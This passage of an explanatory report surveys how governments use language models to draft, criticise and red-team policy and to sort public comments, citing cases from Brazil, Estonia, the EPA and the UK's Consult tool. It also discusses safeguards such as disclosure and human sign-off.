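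In some smaller cases, governments have gone further and used models to draft text. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a water-meter ordinance that ChatGPT had written. The councillor responsible had not told colleagues this before the vote. New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI on the explanatory notes that accompany a bill, where a mistake is less serious than in the law itself.

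Schneier's post also warns that AI could help powerful interests write loopholes too subtle for human readers to notice. That would give legislators a stronger reason to use a model critic, but the people hiding a loophole could run the same critic and revise the text until it found nothing.

### Criticising drafts and simulating opponents

Most governments have yet to adopt AI tools that look for flaws in policy. In Estonia, a member of the public built one that flagged mistakes in legislation, including an error that let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. Prime Minister Kristen Michal then encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills, but there is no programme yet. Italy's lower house has backed a project that checks bills against drafting standards, which is closer to proofreading than to red teaming.

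Little of the reported activity is adversarial, as the EPA's list shows. National Law Review describes seven of the list's 82 entries in some detail, including tools for choosing which hazardous-waste sites to inspect, processing public comments and extracting data from pesticide applications. None of the seven is used to attack a draft rule. Among research organisations, GiveWell's trial is still the best-documented case of adversarial use.

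Official lists of government AI uses probably miss some cases where staff informally ask models to criticize policy drafts. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA Develops New AI Tool to Aid Staff, Not Decide Policy* describes draft EPA rules that would let staff use generative AI for policy analysis, brainstorming and simulations. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report common uses, such as scheduling meetings, once for the whole agency, so an official's use of a general chatbot to attack a draft may not get its own entry.

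Simulated opponents are used mostly in defence. The public cases are products, research and exercises, such as Johns Hopkins APL's software, CSIS's nuclear benchmark and the NATO Arctic game. None shows a government changing a treaty draft because a simulated adversary found a way around it. Defence and foreign ministries may do this in secret, so the public cases could understate how often it happens.

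### A proposal for rulemaking

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) suggests that agencies make criticism by language models an ordinary part of writing rules. Agencies would treat a model like a diligent junior employee. It could explain competing views, play devil's advocate and red-team a proposal before publication, then help sort the comments afterwards. Ascher works at Governing for Impact, a US policy group, and the essay appeared in April on a Harvard law journal's website.

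Ascher's main principle is that an agency shouldn't use a model's output if checking it would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to confirm a model's claim that the rule fits every relevant decision. Ascher therefore doubts whether agencies should use models to review large numbers of comments, because confirming that a summary is complete may mean reading every comment. An agency could instead test the model on past rulemakings, or check the model's summary against a sample of comments that staff independently consider important.

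By the same rule, the drafters of the A–B agreement could use a critic's objection about undeclared data centres, which they could check quickly, but not its assurance that the draft has no other serious flaws, which they could confirm only by redoing the whole review.

The essay also recommends several working practices:

- Staff should ask for objections before the model reaches a conclusion, and avoid prompts that hint at the answer they want.
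- Staff should ask the same question more than once, perhaps with small changes.
- Anyone who reviews the output should also see the prompts that produced it.
- Agencies should produce no more model-written text than their staff have time to check, and senior staff should review work that shapes the content of a rule.

Most of this fits the evidence on sycophancy and variation between runs. The weakest part is Ascher's claim that agreement across several answers justifies more confidence, because repeated runs share the model's blind spots.

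### An instrument for scoring AI governance plans

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, describes a tool that uses models to score AI governance proposals on several policy attributes. The researchers wrote the scoring rubrics using expert input and computer analysis of texts. The scores measure how much a proposal emphasises each attribute, and the tool displays them so that readers can compare proposals. Users can also see the rubrics and weights, and decide whether they share the priorities behind them. The researchers compared commercial models' scores with those of a model trained on the subject and calibrated to the rubrics.

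The instrument measures relevance and alignment with chosen priorities, and the researchers say it doesn't measure whether a policy is effective or desirable. If verification were one of its attributes, the A–B agreement might score well because two of its four promises are about declarations and inspections, even though B could still hide a data centre. Adding a right to visit suspected sites might barely change the score. The instrument could help a think tank see which concerns a set of plans neglects, but someone would still have to check the plans for loopholes.

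### Secrecy, new models and floods of comments

Confidentiality limits what officials can give a model. The draft EPA rules would ban staff from entering sensitive information. Consult avoids part of the problem by running inside the government's own cloud accounts, where DSIT says neither Microsoft nor OpenAI can see the data. Those accounts are for material that the government marks "official-sensitive", a level below secret. That level of protection is enough for consultation responses, but a treaty team's private negotiating limits would often need more.

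Vendors also replace their models, and the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson told Stokel-Walker that she worries about sudden changes and the power this gives suppliers. Test results apply only to the model tested. DSIT's public record from May 2025 names GPT-4o, but its "model version" entry identifies the interface through which Consult reaches the model, not the exact release. DSIT could rerun its tests on each new model, but the 87,738 reviewed answers would be a biased standard because reviewers started from the labels of the model in use at the time. A better model that disagreed with those labels could score worse.

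Participation systems accept text from anyone, which exposes them to fake comments. In 2025 a Southern California air-quality authority received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances, and its board rejected the plan. Skerry calls the comments AI-generated. Government Technology reports that the *Los Angeles Times* traced them to CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform. But Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI in this campaign. In a separate campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people who appeared to have sent comments said they had not. A comment sent under a false signature does the same damage whether a person or an AI wrote it, so AI is only part of the problem.

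Models make mass comment campaigns harder to manage. EPA can publish one sample of a mass mailing and a count of the copies, because the copies are nearly identical. If a model rewrites each one, software may no longer recognise them as copies. A typical Consult answer took 19 seconds to review. At that rate, 20,000 comments would take about 106 hours, and long ones would take longer. The UK government says that experts spent 22 hours checking more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. That is less than two seconds per response, so they can't have read them all.

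Officials could also use a model to filter out critics. In 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency had ChatGPT decide, in fewer than 120 characters, whether humanities grants involved diversity programmes that they wanted to cut. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights lawyer quoted in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), warns that an agency could just as easily discard every comment that mentions race or gender.

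### Which safeguards are compulsory

Few of the precautions that researchers recommend for model critics are official requirements.

| Safeguard | US federal rulemaking | The UK's Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Congress requires agencies to list their AI uses; their duty to disclose AI use in each rule is unsettled | DSIT has published a record, the code and evaluations |
| Human sign-off | EPA requires human supervision of comment sorting | Officials approve the themes but need not read every response |
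| Saved prompts and outputs | No clear duty to publish them | The software stores labels and reviewers' changes |
| Several models | No known requirement | The 2025 record names one model |

US courts may decide whether agencies must disclose how they use AI in rulemaking. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, requires agencies to reveal the important facts and data behind a proposed rule and to explain any computer model they rely on. In an earlier essay, *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher says these requirements arguably extend to AI, but accepts that they may not cover every use. Ascher's organisation asked one agency for its prompts, the model's outputs and an account of how staff had checked them. The National Student Legal Defense Network has sued the Education Department to find out how much it used AI in rulemaking.

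Human sign-off is the most common safeguard, but it can mean anything from rewriting a summary to glancing at a dashboard. A court can strike down a rule if the agency failed to answer a significant comment, so agencies have a strong reason to check how they sort comments. They have no comparable reason to have a model or a person attack the draft before they publish it. US negotiators working on the A–B agreement would have even fewer duties, because the Act's comment requirements don't cover foreign affairs.
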